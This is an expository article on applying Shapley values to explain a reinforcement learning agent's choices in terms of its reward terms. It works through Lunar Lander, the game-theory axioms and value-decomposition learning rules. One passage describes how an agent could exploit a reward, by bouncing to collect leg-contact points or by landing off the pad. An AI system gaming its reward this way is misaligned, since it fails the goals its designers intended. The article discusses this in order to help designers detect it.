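# Shapley values for attributing a reinforcement learning agent's choices to the terms of its reward

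## Rewards with several terms and the question of which one drove a choice

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns how to act from a numerical reward. Designers often build that reward by adding up several terms, such as progress toward a goal, safety and energy use. The agent learns from the total, so its choices do not show which term drove them. The Shapley value, a rule Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's joint result among its members, is one candidate for measuring how much each reward term accounts for an agent's preference for one action over another.

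### States, actions and action values

At each step the agent observes a state, a description of its current situation, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a reward. The agent chooses its actions using a policy, a rule that maps each state to an action or to a probability for each possible action. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek's *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) gives the agent's objective as finding a policy that maximises the expected return. The return is the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a common setting, 100 points that arrive 100 steps from now count for about 37.

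The action value, written Q, is the expected return after the agent takes a particular action in a particular state and then follows its policy:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …], where s₀ = s and a₀ = a.

Here E is the average over all chance outcomes. The first action need not be the one the policy would choose, so Q also covers actions the agent passed over. The quantity to explain is the action preference, which is the difference in action value between two actions in the same state, Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂). For example, if firing an engine has an action value of 140 and doing nothing has a value of 132 (invented figures), the agent prefers firing by 8 points.

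### A reward with nine terms

Where a reward has m terms, one can usually write it as a weighted sum:

R(s, a) = w₁R₁(s, a) + w₂R₂(s, a) + … + wₘRₘ(s, a).

Each Rᵢ is a separately defined reward term and each wᵢ is its weight. One example is *Lunar Lander*, a test task from Gymnasium, a public library of simulated environments. The agent steers a spacecraft down to a landing pad. Its state is eight numbers, which give two position coordinates, two velocity components, the angle, the rotation speed, and whether each of the two legs is touching the ground. In the basic version, the agent has four actions. It can fire the main engine, the left engine or the right engine, or do nothing.

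*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, 2022) splits the Lunar Lander reward into nine terms. The sizes of the terms given below come from Oleg Klimov's *lunar_lander.py*, the source file for an older version of the task.

| Term | What changes it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Landing | the craft comes to rest | +100, once |
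| Crash | the craft hits the ground or leaves the screen | −100, once |
| Main engine | firing the main engine | −0.3 per frame at full power |
| Side engines | firing a side engine | −0.03 per frame at full power |
| Position | distance from the pad | −100 × distance |
| Velocity | speed | −100 × speed |
| Angle | tilt away from upright | −100 × tilt |
| Left leg | contact with the ground | +10 |
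| Right leg | contact with the ground | +10 |

The last five are shaping terms, which guide the agent before the final outcome. The code adds the change in each term from one step to the next, so a craft loses points when it drifts away from the pad and regains them when it drifts back.

The reward is a plain sum of its terms except on the last step of an episode that ends in a landing or a crash, when the code replaces the sum with +100 or −100. The weighted sum is exact on that step only if every other term is counted as zero.

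The designer chooses both the weights and the list of terms. The position term can be written as "100 × distance" with a weight of 1, or as "distance" with a weight of 100, and the agent will behave identically. MacGlashan and colleagues normally set every weight to 1 and leave the coefficients inside the terms. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, counted eight terms in the same task because they treated contact by either leg as a single term. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a version for research on agents with several objectives, has four: the final outcome, all the shaping together, and the fuel used by each of the two kinds of engine.

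### Why the weights do not identify the cause

The term with the largest weight may not matter most. One reason is that each weight multiplies a quantity with its own range. If two terms both have a weight of 1, one that varies between 0 and 100 will affect the total reward far more than one that varies between 0 and 1.

Researchers who train language models on several rewards have run into a version of this problem. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt, adds up the rewards of each, and divides by the spread of the totals within the group. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into programs, notes that high-variance terms can dominate the total even when other terms have substantial weights. *GDPO* (2026) proposed rescaling each reward separately before adding them. *CorrGRPO* (2026) attributes part of the problem to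 the divisor, which the reward with the largest scale can largely determine, although the weights keep their proportions in the sum being divided. These papers concern the training signal, not the choices of a finished agent, but the point about units applies to both.

A term's weight also does not show when its reward arrives, or what errors a delay can cause in what the agent learns. The agent gets 10 points as soon as a leg touches the ground, but the 100 points for landing come later, so the discount shrinks them. MacGlashan and colleagues found that the simulator waits many steps after touchdown before it grants the landing reward. The agent's observations stay constant during the wait, so it could not tell how near the reward was. Over the last 25 steps of successful landings, the correlation between predicted and actual landing return was only 0.52. It rose to 0.996 once they added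 a feature that counted the time since the craft stopped moving.

Finally, a reward term may have the same value whatever the agent does. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) mentions a format reward, given for laying out an answer correctly, that can equal 1 for every answer in a group. It then adds the same amount to every total, so it doesn't favour any answer. MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate the same case for an agent with continuous actions, where one term makes up a large part of the action value but has almost no effect on the choice because it is nearly the same for every action.

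In an invented example, a delivery robot whose reward has three terms stands at a junction between a short corridor and a long one. The discount factor γ is 0.99. The robot immediately receives 1 point for being switched on, with a weight of 10. A collision subtracts 1 point, with a weight of 5, and the short corridor has a 2% chance of an immediate collision. Delivery earns 20 points, with a weight of 1, and takes 50 steps by the short corridor or 100 by the long one.

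| Term | Weight | Short corridor | Long corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched on | 10 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| Safety | 5 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Delivery | 1 | 12.1 | 7.3 | 4.8 |
| Total | | 22.0 | 17.3 | 4.7 |

The robot prefers the short corridor by 4.7 points. Nearly all of that preference comes from the term with the smallest weight, and none of it comes from the term with the largest.

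MacGlashan and colleagues devised a measure called influence, which compares how the agent would adjust its action with and without a given term. They applied it to a simulated two-legged walker on an obstacle course, with every weight fixed at 1. Early in training, the penalty for falling dominated the agent's decisions, and later the reward for forward progress did. Within a single episode of a trained walker, forward progress dominated except at two points, one where the walker risked falling into a pit and another after which it could no longer advance. Because the weights were constant, they cannot explain why the dominant term changed.

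### Games, coalitions and marginal contributions

Subtraction was enough in the robot example because the robot's later movements were the same whichever terms we counted. But the effect of one term can depend on which others are present. If the designer had left out the delivery term, the robot might have stood still, and the safety term would then have had a different effect.

Cooperative game theory was developed to handle this kind of dependence. It starts with a set of players. A coalition is any subset of the players, including the empty set and the full set, and a game is a function that assigns a number to every coalition. The number represents whatever the coalition achieves, which need not be money or a score in the ordinary sense.

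Beechey and colleagues illustrate the idea with a parliament of 100 members, in which parties A and B have 49 seats each and party C has 2. A vote passes with a simple majority. The game assigns a value of 1 to a coalition that can pass a vote and 0 to one that cannot. A coalition needs at least two parties to pass a vote, and any two are enough.

A player's marginal contribution is the change in the game's number when that player joins a coalition. If C joins A, a failing vote passes, so C's marginal contribution is 1. C adds 0 if it joins A and B together, because the vote would have passed anyway, and 0 if it comes first, because 2 seats alone can't pass a vote. The Shapley value averages these contributions over all the orders in which the players can join, and here it gives each party one third. Party C, with 2 seats, has the same power over the outcome as a party with 49. The weight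 on a reward term can be similarly misleading about that term's influence on the agent's choice.

For an agent, the players are its reward terms, and a coalition is a subset of those terms, treated as the only ones present. The number assigned to a coalition might be the lander's preference for firing the main engine over doing nothing, calculated with those terms alone. The crash penalty's marginal contribution to a coalition is the amount by which that preference changes when the penalty is added. This description leaves open whether the agent keeps behaving as it did when a term is missing or adapts to the remaining terms, and the choice matters a good deal.

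### Who the players are

Shapley values are already common in reinforcement learning, but published work mostly divides credit among players other than reward terms. Beechey and colleagues measure how each feature of the state, such as a vehicle's speed, affects the agent's behaviour, its return and its predictions of that return. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) also uses state features, including 16 that a neural network extracts from the screen of an Atari game. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) divides credit among the agents in a team of language models, though in practice its method compares the team's result with and without each worker instead of averaging over all coalitions.

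Two further studies assign credit to parts of a single language model's output. *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) splits the score of one response among its words, phrases or sentences. *SAVOIR* (Feng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides a dialogue's value among an agent's utterances. Although its subtitle contains the phrase "reward attribution", it does not attribute a choice to parts of the reward.

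Attributing a choice to state features, which the agent observes, answers a different question from attributing the same choice to reward terms, which its designer wrote. Suppose the lander fires its main engine. An attribution to state features might show that its high downward speed mattered most. An attribution to reward terms might show that the velocity term mattered more than the crash penalty, and that fuel cost counted against firing.

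Most explanations of an agent's choices in terms of reward do not use Shapley values. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviewed more than 250 papers from before 2025 and counted 54 works that explain an action by the importance of state features and 10 that explain it by expected reward. Eight of those 10 keep a separate action value for each reward term. Searches of arXiv up to December 2026 found no study that explains a choice of action by treating reward terms as the players of a Shapley game. The idea combines two established lines of work, but nobody appears to have tested it.

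### What a designer might want from the answer

The most modest use is to explain one choice. Juozapaitis and colleagues give the example of an agent that swerves in a racing game, where an observer cannot tell whether it meant to get closer to the goal or avoid an obstacle. The action values show how strongly the agent preferred to swerve, but not why. The problem grows with the number of terms, and the same paper notes that the reward for an agent that plays the video game Dota 2 is the sum of more than ten types of reward.

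A designer may also want to check for misweighted terms, whose weights give them more or less influence over behaviour than the designer intended. Juozapaitis and colleagues were surprised to find that the shaping terms governed almost every decision their trained landers made. Near the pad, where one would expect the crash penalty to matter most, the velocity and distance terms determined the choice. MacGlashan and colleagues saw a similar pattern across ten training runs, in which position, angle and velocity kept a large influence and several other terms never gained much. The two studies used different measures, and in both the shaping terms had more influence than the 100-point outcomes would suggest. However, both measures describe agents trained on the existing weights, and MacGlashan and colleagues caution that a designer can't use them to predict what will happen after retraining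 on new ones.

The most ambitious use of these attributions is to warn of exploitation. An agent exploits a term when it raises that term in a way that fails to serve, or damages, what the designer wanted. The lander's leg terms show how easily a reward can become exploitable. The code subtracts the 10 points when a leg loses contact with the ground, and a comment beside it explains that this is deliberate. If the designer had rewarded each touch and subtracted nothing, an agent could have collected points by bouncing. The landing term is still exploitable to a lesser degree, since it gives 100 points to any craft that comes to rest, on or off the pad. An agent that settled quickly on the nearest flat ground would collect all 100, and only the position term would count against it. Recognising this as a failure requires a measure of what the designer wants that is separate from the training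 reward, such as the share of flights that end on the pad.

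## Averaging over the orders in which terms are added

A term's marginal contribution depends on which terms are already present. Suppose an agent has three reward terms, progress (P), safety (S) and energy (E), and a game assigns each coalition of terms a value equal to the agent's preference for one action over another under that coalition. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Terms present | Preference |
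|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| P | 6 |
| S | 2 |
| E | −3 |
| P and S | 12 |
| P and E | 3 |
| S and E | −1 |
| P, S and E | 6 |

Safety adds 6 points if progress is already present but only 2 if it comes first. The preference to explain is the 6 points in the last row, and neither of the two simplest measures divides it exactly. The stand-alone effects, measured with each term by itself, are 6, 2 and −3, which sum to 5. The leave-one-out effects, measured by removing each term in turn from the full set, are 7, 3 and −6, which sum to 4.

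In *The Shapley Value*, Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham give the extreme case of a game that is worth 1 when every player is present and 0 otherwise. Removing any one player reduces the value from 1 to 0, so each player has a leave-one-out effect of 1, and these effects add up to more than the total value of 1.

Shapley's solution is to add the terms one at a time, record the change each one makes, and average each term's changes over every possible order (six orders for three terms).

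| Order | Progress adds | Safety adds | Energy adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, S, E | 6 | 6 | −6 |
| P, E, S | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| S, P, E | 10 | 2 | −6 |
| S, E, P | 7 | 2 | −3 |
| E, P, S | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| E, S, P | 7 | 2 | −3 |
| Average | 7 | 3 | −4 |

Every row adds up to 6, because its steps go from 0 with no terms to 6 with all three. The averages therefore also add up to 6. Progress receives 7 points, which is more than the whole preference, and energy receives −4. Signed points describe these shares better than percentages, because "progress explains 117% of the choice" would be arithmetically correct but a poor explanation.

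### The formula and its weights

For a game v with n terms, the Shapley value of term i is

φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) × Σ [v(B ∪ {i}) − v(B)],

where the sum runs over all n! orders and B is the set of terms that come before i in each order. Many orders repeat the same marginal contribution, since only the membership of B matters and not its sequence. Grouping them gives a sum over coalitions:

φᵢ(v) = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)].

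Here C runs over every coalition that leaves out i, and |C| is the number of terms in C. The weight is the fraction of orders in which exactly the terms in C come before i. Those terms can be ordered in |C|! ways, and the terms after i in (n − |C| − 1)! ways.

With three terms, the weight is 1/3 when i is added first, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions with one other term, and 1/3 when i is added last. The Shapley value of progress is therefore (1/3)(6) + (1/6)(10) + (1/6)(6) + (1/3)(7) = 7, as in the table.

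One can also get the weights by choosing the size of C at random, with every size from 0 to n − 1 equally likely, and then choosing a coalition of that size at random. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described the value in similar terms, as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. (Making every coalition equally likely, whatever its size, gives a rival measure, the Banzhaf value.)

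Lunar Lander's reward has nine terms. In the crash penalty's Shapley value, its stand-alone effect and its leave-one-out effect each have a weight of 1/9. The other 254 coalitions share the remaining 7/9, and each of the 70 coalitions with four other terms has a weight of 1/630.

### Four axioms

Shapley proved in 1953 that this average is the only rule with certain properties, called axioms. Modern accounts usually list four. Shapley listed three, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value*, because one of his axioms combined two of the modern ones. For any coalition that includes every player who affects the game, that axiom requires the members' shares to add up to the coalition's number. This is the efficiency axiom below when the coalition is the full set of players, and it gives the null player axiom when the coalition leaves out only a player who has no effect.

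Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the agent's action preference with all reward terms minus its preference with none. With no reward terms, every action has a value of 0 and the agent has no preference, so the shares add up to the whole action preference. If the lander prefers firing its engine by 8 points, the shares of its nine terms must total 8.

Symmetry requires that two terms receive equal shares if they make the same marginal contribution to every coalition containing neither of them. The lander's left-leg and right-leg terms would meet this condition if the craft were upright and the two actions affected both legs alike. The terms' names and the order in which the designer wrote them do not affect their shares.

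The null player axiom gives a share of 0 to any term that never changes the game's number, whichever other terms are present. The delivery robot's reward for being switched on is an example, provided the robot's later movements stay the same. A term with a leave-one-out effect of 0 isn't necessarily null. In the parliament example, party C adds nothing to A and B together but still receives one third.

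A term can also have a share of 0 without being null. Suppose progress alone gives a preference of 1, safety alone gives 3, and both together give 2. Progress adds 1 if it comes first and subtracts 1 if it comes second, so its share is 0 although it changes the preference in both orders. Grabisch, Labreuche and Ridaoui (2019), in *On importance indices in multicriteria decision making*, describe a related cancellation. Raising the temperature of an office first improves working conditions and then worsens them, so the average change can be near zero. They propose a second index that adds up the absolute values of the changes.

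Two games with the same players can be added by summing their values for each coalition. Additivity requires each player's share in the new game to equal the sum of its shares in the original two. For example, if the progress term has a share of 7 in one state's game and 1 in another's, its share in the summed game must be 8.

### Why only one rule satisfies all four

The proof splits a game into a sum of multiples of unanimity games, which are simple enough that the axioms determine each player's share. The unanimity game for a coalition T gives 1 to every coalition that contains all of T, and 0 to every other coalition.

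Any game is a sum of such pieces, with a coefficient m(T) for each non-empty coalition T. To find the coefficients, start with the single terms, for which m is just the game's number. Then work up through larger coalitions, each time subtracting what the smaller ones already account for:

m(T) = v(T) − Σ m(R), where R runs over all smaller non-empty coalitions inside T.

Each step has only one possible result, so the game can be split in only one way. In the example, m is 6 for progress, 2 for safety and −3 for energy. Progress and safety together give 12, which is 4 more than the sum of their separate effects, so m is 4 for that pair. It is 0 for the other two pairs. These coefficients add to 9, but the full set gives 6, so m is −3 for all three terms together.

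The axioms then determine the shares as follows.

1. In the piece for a coalition T, any term outside T is a null player and receives 0.
2. The terms inside T are interchangeable, so symmetry gives them equal shares.
3. The full set has the number m(T) in this piece, so efficiency requires those equal shares to add up to m(T). Each is therefore m(T)/|T|.
4. Additivity lets us add up the pieces.

The result is

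φᵢ(v) = Σ m(T)/|T|, where T runs over all coalitions that contain i.

In the example, progress receives 6 + 4/2 − 3/3 = 7, safety receives 2 + 4/2 − 3/3 = 3, and energy receives −3 − 3/3 = −4.

This argument shows that at most one rule can satisfy the axioms, and the average over orders does satisfy them. The contributions in each order add up to the number for the full set, which gives efficiency, and a null player contributes 0 in every order. Swapping two interchangeable terms in every order turns the list of contributions for one into the list for the other, so their averages are equal. Marginal contributions are differences between the game's numbers, so they add when two games are added.

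When terms are added one by one, m(T) is included only once the last member of T is added, and that member is credited with all of it. In a random order, each member of T is equally likely to be last, so each is credited with m(T)/|T| on average, which is why the two formulas agree.

Shapley's original theorem covered superadditive games, in which combining two non-overlapping coalitions never gives less than the sum of what they give separately. Reward terms often conflict, which can break this condition. In the example, progress and safety together give 12 and energy alone gives −3, a sum of 9, but all three together give only 6. *On the uniqueness of the Shapley value* extended the theorem to all games, so the result also holds for conflicting terms.

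If any one of the axioms is dropped, the Shapley value is no longer the only solution. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, point this out for symmetry, the null player axiom and additivity. Without symmetry, one could always use a single fixed order. Without the null player axiom, one could divide the total equally among all the terms, including those that do nothing. This equal division satisfies efficiency, symmetry and additivity, so the null player axiom does not follow from the other three, contrary to what Beechey and colleagues state. Without efficiency, one could give every term 0.

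Kumar and colleagues note that if only the additivity requirement is dropped, a rule can give null players nothing and divide the total equally among the other players. In the example, no term is null, so each would receive 2 points. Energy would get the same credit as progress, even though adding energy lowers the preference in every order.

### Young's theorem

Additivity is the hardest axiom to defend as a matter of fairness, because it relates the game in question to other games and their sums. The economist H. Peyton Young avoided it by proving, in *Monotonic solutions of cooperative games* (1985), that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry and a condition called strong monotonicity. He had circulated a proof in 1982 in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value without Linearity*.

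Strong monotonicity compares the same player in two games. If the player's marginal contribution to every coalition is at least as large in the first game as in the second, its share must be at least as large too. For example, if a designer retrains the agent and the safety term now adds at least as much to every coalition as it did before, that term's share can't fall, however the other terms' contributions have changed.

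This condition implies that a term's share depends only on its own marginal contributions. If those contributions are the same in two games, the condition applies in both directions, so the term's shares in the two games must be equal. Together with symmetry and efficiency, this implies the null player axiom. In a game that gives 0 to every coalition, symmetry and efficiency make every share 0. A null player's marginal contributions in any game are the same as in this one, so its share is also 0.

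The rest of the proof removes pieces from the game until symmetry and efficiency can determine the remaining shares. Young's version covers superadditive games, but the steps are simpler if all games are allowed. To find energy's share in the example, we remove every piece that doesn't involve energy, since those pieces never affect its marginal contributions. The remaining pieces are −3 for energy alone and −3 for all three terms, so the smaller game has a total of −6.

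The piece for energy alone doesn't affect progress's share in this smaller game, so we can remove it too. That leaves only the −3 for all three terms, and symmetry and efficiency give each term −1. Progress therefore receives −1 in the smaller game, and so does safety by the same reasoning. By efficiency, energy receives the remaining −4, which is its Shapley value. For a general game, the proof repeats this kind of reduction by induction on the number of pieces. Any terms that appear in every piece are interchangeable, so they divide whatever remains equally.

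Young pointed out that his proof needs only one consequence of strong monotonicity, which is that a player's share depends only on that player's own marginal contributions. He considered this condition much weaker than additivity and the null player axiom combined, and seemingly only slightly stronger than the null player axiom alone. The theorem is useful here because the game changes whenever the agent trains further or reaches a new state. It also means that someone who rejects additivity must reject strong monotonicity, symmetry or efficiency as well to avoid the Shapley value.

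### Do the axioms suit reward terms?

Kumar and colleagues quote a textbook in which the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein call additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two". Kumar and colleagues add that the sum of two games often has no particular meaning. For reward terms, the sum sometimes does have a meaning. Airiau notes in *Cooperative Games Lecture 7* that additivity is desirable if a payoff is interpreted as an expected payoff, and an average over states is an expected payoff.

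Suppose a designer wants to know how much each term contributes to the lander's preference for firing over doing nothing across 1,000 states. The designer can calculate the shares in each state and average them, or average the preferences first and calculate the shares once, and get the same answer. However, a term that adds 5 points in half the states and subtracts 5 in the other half will average 0, so the shares for each state are worth keeping.

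Justifying Shapley values by axioms, without appealing to averages, requires additivity only for a limited set of games. Neyman (1989), in *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value*, showed that the axioms determine the shares for a given game even if they apply only to its subgames and to sums and differences of those subgames. A subgame is the original game with some players made permanently ineffective. For an agent, the subgames would be versions of the same comparison with some reward terms switched off, so the argument needn't refer to unrelated agents or tasks.

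Additivity applies to sums of separate games, not to the terms within a single game, so the most reward an agent can get from several terms need not equal the sum of the most it can get from each. In an invented one-step task, an agent can go left for 10 points of progress or right for 8 points of safety. The value of a set of terms is the most reward the agent can get from them. Progress alone gives 10 and safety alone gives 8, but both together give 10, because the agent can't go both ways. The Shapley values are 6 for progress and 4 for safety, and no axiom requires them to total 18.

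The additivity of Shapley values doesn't let a designer find the shares for a combined reward function by adding the shares for the two original functions. The best policy for the combined reward may not be the best for either one, so the combined reward's game is generally not the sum of the two original games.

In research on decisions with several criteria, Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche (2017) argue in *Axiomatization of an importance index for k-ary games* that efficiency has no justification when the aim is to measure how important each criterion is, especially if a higher level of a criterion isn't always better. Their example is human comfort, which depends on temperature, humidity and air speed and is greatest at intermediate levels. A room with all three at their maximum might be no more comfortable than one with all three at their minimum. Efficiency would then require the criteria's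 shares of the difference in comfort to add up to zero, although all three criteria matter. They propose instead an index that measures the average effect of raising a criterion by one level.

Their objection is weaker when there is a definite difference to divide. If an agent prefers one action by 8 points, shares that sum to 11 don't explain where the 8 points came from. Labreuche himself used efficiency for this purpose. In *Explaining Multi-Criteria Decision Aiding Models with an Extended Shapley Value*, Labreuche and Fossier (2018) divide the difference in score between two options, such as the priority that a maritime patrol gives to two ships. They change one attribute at a time from its value in the first option to its value in the second, and average the resulting changes in score over the permitted orders. When the criteria have no sub-groups, every order is permitted and the result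 is the Shapley value.

Efficiency is harder to justify if the question is how much safety matters to the agent in general. Preferences in different states can have opposite signs, so their total may be close to zero even if every choice is clear-cut. Averaging the absolute value of each term's share would then describe the agent better, although these averages would no longer add up to the average preference.

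Symmetry could be too strict if the terms have a natural order. Kumar and colleagues describe a proposal by Frye, Feige and Rowat for attributing predictions to input features, which counts only orders that place causes before their effects. Similarly, a designer who built a reward around the landing outcome and later added shaping terms to help the agent learn might count only orders that start with the outcome. The attributions would then reflect the history of the design. Without a reason to prefer certain orders, averaging over all of them avoids an arbitrary choice.

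### Do the numbers answer a useful question?

Kumar and colleagues raise the most serious objection. They accept that the axioms determine how to divide a game's total, but argue that this does not show that the resulting numbers answer a causal question or help a person understand a model. Their paper is about Shapley values for the input features of a predictive model, where the players are facts such as an applicant's income.

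One of their examples is a model that multiplies its inputs together, where the inputs are independent and each averages zero. If any input is unknown, the expected prediction is 0, so every coalition except the full set has the value 0. All the inputs then receive equal shares, even if one is far larger than the others. These shares are correct for that game, but the game's values don't reflect the inputs' relative sizes, which a user might want to compare.

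*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls Shapley values for explainability fundamentally flawed because they can give 0 to a relevant feature and a non-zero share to an irrelevant one. The paper attributes these failures partly to the fact that game theory allows every coalition, and argues that some sets of features should not count when explaining a prediction. This supports the view that such failures depend on which game one builds, and that one should judge the game before relying on the axioms.

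Removing a reward term avoids one difficulty of removing a feature. An analyst who removes a feature must decide what the model should receive in its place, and Kumar and colleagues show that the usual choices either require a further model of how the features are related or feed the model unrealistic combinations. A reward term can be removed by setting its weight to 0, and the remaining reward is still well defined. But a lander that has only the fuel penalties left might never fire an engine, and it is debatable whether we can learn anything from its preferences about the agent that the designer trained.

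Kumar and colleagues also draw on research into how people explain events, which finds that people usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. A Shapley explanation of a prediction compares it with the average prediction, which may not be an outcome anyone expected. An action preference suits such questions better because it already compares two actions the agent could take.

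The averaging can still hide the effect of deleting a term, which a designer may want to know. Suppose an agent has two penalties for approaching a cliff edge, and either one is enough to make it prefer the safe path by 10 points. Having both penalties also gives a preference of 10 points, so each receives a share of 5. If the designer deletes one, the preference stays at 10 points instead of falling by 5.

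A positive share also doesn't mean that more of the same thing would help. In another example from Kumar and colleagues, a model's score is 2 − (x − 1)², where x varies around an average of 0. Someone with x = 1 has the highest possible score, and x receives a share of +2. Any change in x would lower the score, but that person might conclude from the positive share that a higher x would raise it. A designer could make the same mistake by increasing the weight of a reward term because its share is positive.

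There is some evidence that people misread Shapley values. Kumar and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues of data scientists who used SHAP, a popular software tool that explains predictions using Shapley values. Many misunderstood what SHAP calculated but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use. In a separate experiment, Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. Neither study involved reward terms, but a designer reading a list of shares could be just as overconfident.

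A term's Shapley value is an average of the effects of adding that term to different coalitions of the other terms. It has a causal meaning only if the game's values match what would happen if the terms were actually changed in those ways. A designer deciding whether to delete one of the cliff penalties needs only one of these effects, the leave-one-out effect, which compares the full reward with the reward without that penalty. It must be calculated in a game that lets the agent change its behaviour after the deletion.

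## Splitting a preference while the policy stays fixed

The simplest game built from reward terms keeps the agent's policy fixed. The agent takes one of the two actions being compared and then follows the policy it learned from the full reward. A coalition only determines which terms count toward the score. An action's value under a fixed policy is a sum with one part for each reward term. Each term therefore makes the same marginal contribution whichever other terms are present, and averaging over the orders in which terms are added does not change that contribution.

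### Why action values add up

Let π be any policy. Write Qᵢ(s, a) for the action value of term i alone, which is the expected discounted sum of Rᵢ after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows π. To relate these term values to the total, put the weighted sum of rewards into the definition of Q:

Q(s, a) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)] = E[Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ wᵢRᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)].

The weights are constants and the sums can be taken in either order, so we can collect each term's rewards over time:

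Q(s, a) = E[Σᵢ wᵢ Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)].

The expectation of a sum equals the sum of the expectations, even when the quantities are correlated. Therefore

Q(s, a) = Σᵢ wᵢ E[Σₜ γᵗ Rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ)] = Σᵢ wᵢQᵢ(s, a).

MacGlashan and colleagues give this proof line by line. The reward must be a weighted sum, but each term can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the state. Every Qᵢ must also be defined for the same policy. The policy need not be sensible, and in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues derived the same identity even for an agent that picks every action at random.

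Researchers call this split "value decomposition." Because the term values don't include the weights, a designer can recalculate the current policy's total for any set of weights without retraining.

Since the identity holds for any fixed policy, one can also estimate the term values after training by recording each term's reward as the agent acts. Patel, Abdu Jyothi and Narodytska (2024) present such a method in *CrystalBox*, which works with any trained controller in the computer systems they study. If the reward code returns only a total, the terms must first be separated. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite the Python reward function so that it returns each term separately. *TalkToAgent* can also split an action value by time to show when rewards are expected.

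### Three ways to learn the term values

Agents usually learn action values from experience, and the term values they learn may not belong to the policy they follow. Juozapaitis and colleagues compared three learning rules that share one basic update. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives rᵢ from term i and arrives in state s′. The update moves Qᵢ(s, a) part of the way toward

rᵢ + γQᵢ(s′, a′).

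The second part represents all the reward the term will contribute later. It depends on a′, the next action assumed in the update, and the three rules differ only in how they choose a′.

| Rule | Assumed next action | What the term values describe |
|---|---|---|
| HRA (hybrid reward architecture) | the best one for that term alone | a different policy for each term |
| drSARSA (decomposed reward SARSA) | the one the agent takes while exploring | the exploring policy |
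| drQ (decomposed reward Q-learning) | the best one for the total | the optimal policy for the full reward |

Under HRA, each Qᵢ converges to the most the agent could collect from term i if it ignored the others. The agent then picks the action with the highest sum of the Qᵢ. Van Seijen and colleagues designed the method to speed up learning, and it reached above-human performance on the video game *Ms. Pac-Man*. They acknowledged that the sum differs from the true optimal value and that acting on it generally does not give an optimal policy.

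*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) explains how an agent can get stuck between two goals. The agent can go to either goal, which ends the episode, or stay where it is. Suppose each goal is worth 10 points and the discount factor is 0.9 (the figures are invented). HRA gives staying a value of 18, or 9 for each goal, because each term's value assumes that the agent will go to that term's goal next. Going to a goal scores only 10, so the agent stays, and it does the same every time it faces the choice. An explanation would credit each goal with 9 points for staying, although an agent that never moves collects nothing from either.

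The same thing happened in Pac-Boy, a maze game with fruit and ghosts. With the discount factor at 0.9, Laroche and colleagues' HRA-style agent went to the centre of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came too close. Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 produced near-optimal play but made the agent short-sighted, and it performed worse when the researchers added noise to the rewards.

drSARSA comes from earlier work on several learners controlling one agent. Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, showed that the joint policy is globally optimal if each learner uses Sarsa, a standard method that learns the value of the behaviour it observes. They also found that separate Q-learning for each term, which is what HRA does, leads to suboptimal behaviour.

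drSARSA learns from behaviour that includes exploration, the random actions an agent takes to learn. Suppose an agent with four possible actions walks beside a cliff and acts at random 10% of the time. It steps off by accident on 2.5% of its moves, so a 10-point penalty lowers its average reward by about a quarter of a point per step. Designers normally switch exploration off after training, and the agent then never falls, but the learned values still include the loss. Juozapaitis and colleagues note that exploring less would not solve this problem, because an explanation needs accurate values for the actions the agent rejects, and the agent has to try those actions to learn their values.

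### Why drQ converges to the right values

drQ finds the action with the highest total value in the next state and uses it to update every term. Juozapaitis and colleagues adapted it from a method for teams of agents and proved that it converges when the values are stored in a table. The proof needs the usual conditions for Q-learning, including that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

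The argument has two stages. If we add up the updates for all the terms, we get

Σᵢ rᵢ + γ Σᵢ Qᵢ(s′, a′) = r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a),

because a′ is by definition the action with the highest total. This is the ordinary Q-learning update for the full reward, so the total converges to the optimal action value.

Individual terms are harder, because a′ can keep changing while the total is still inaccurate. But once the total is accurate enough, the action with the highest total in each state is the optimal one and stays the same. From then on, each term's update evaluates one fixed policy. Each update shrinks the remaining error by a factor of γ on average, so the term values approach those of the optimal policy.

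This second stage is simplest when each state has a single best action. If two actions have the same total value but different values for the individual reward terms, the term values depend on which action the agent goes on to take, even though the total does not.

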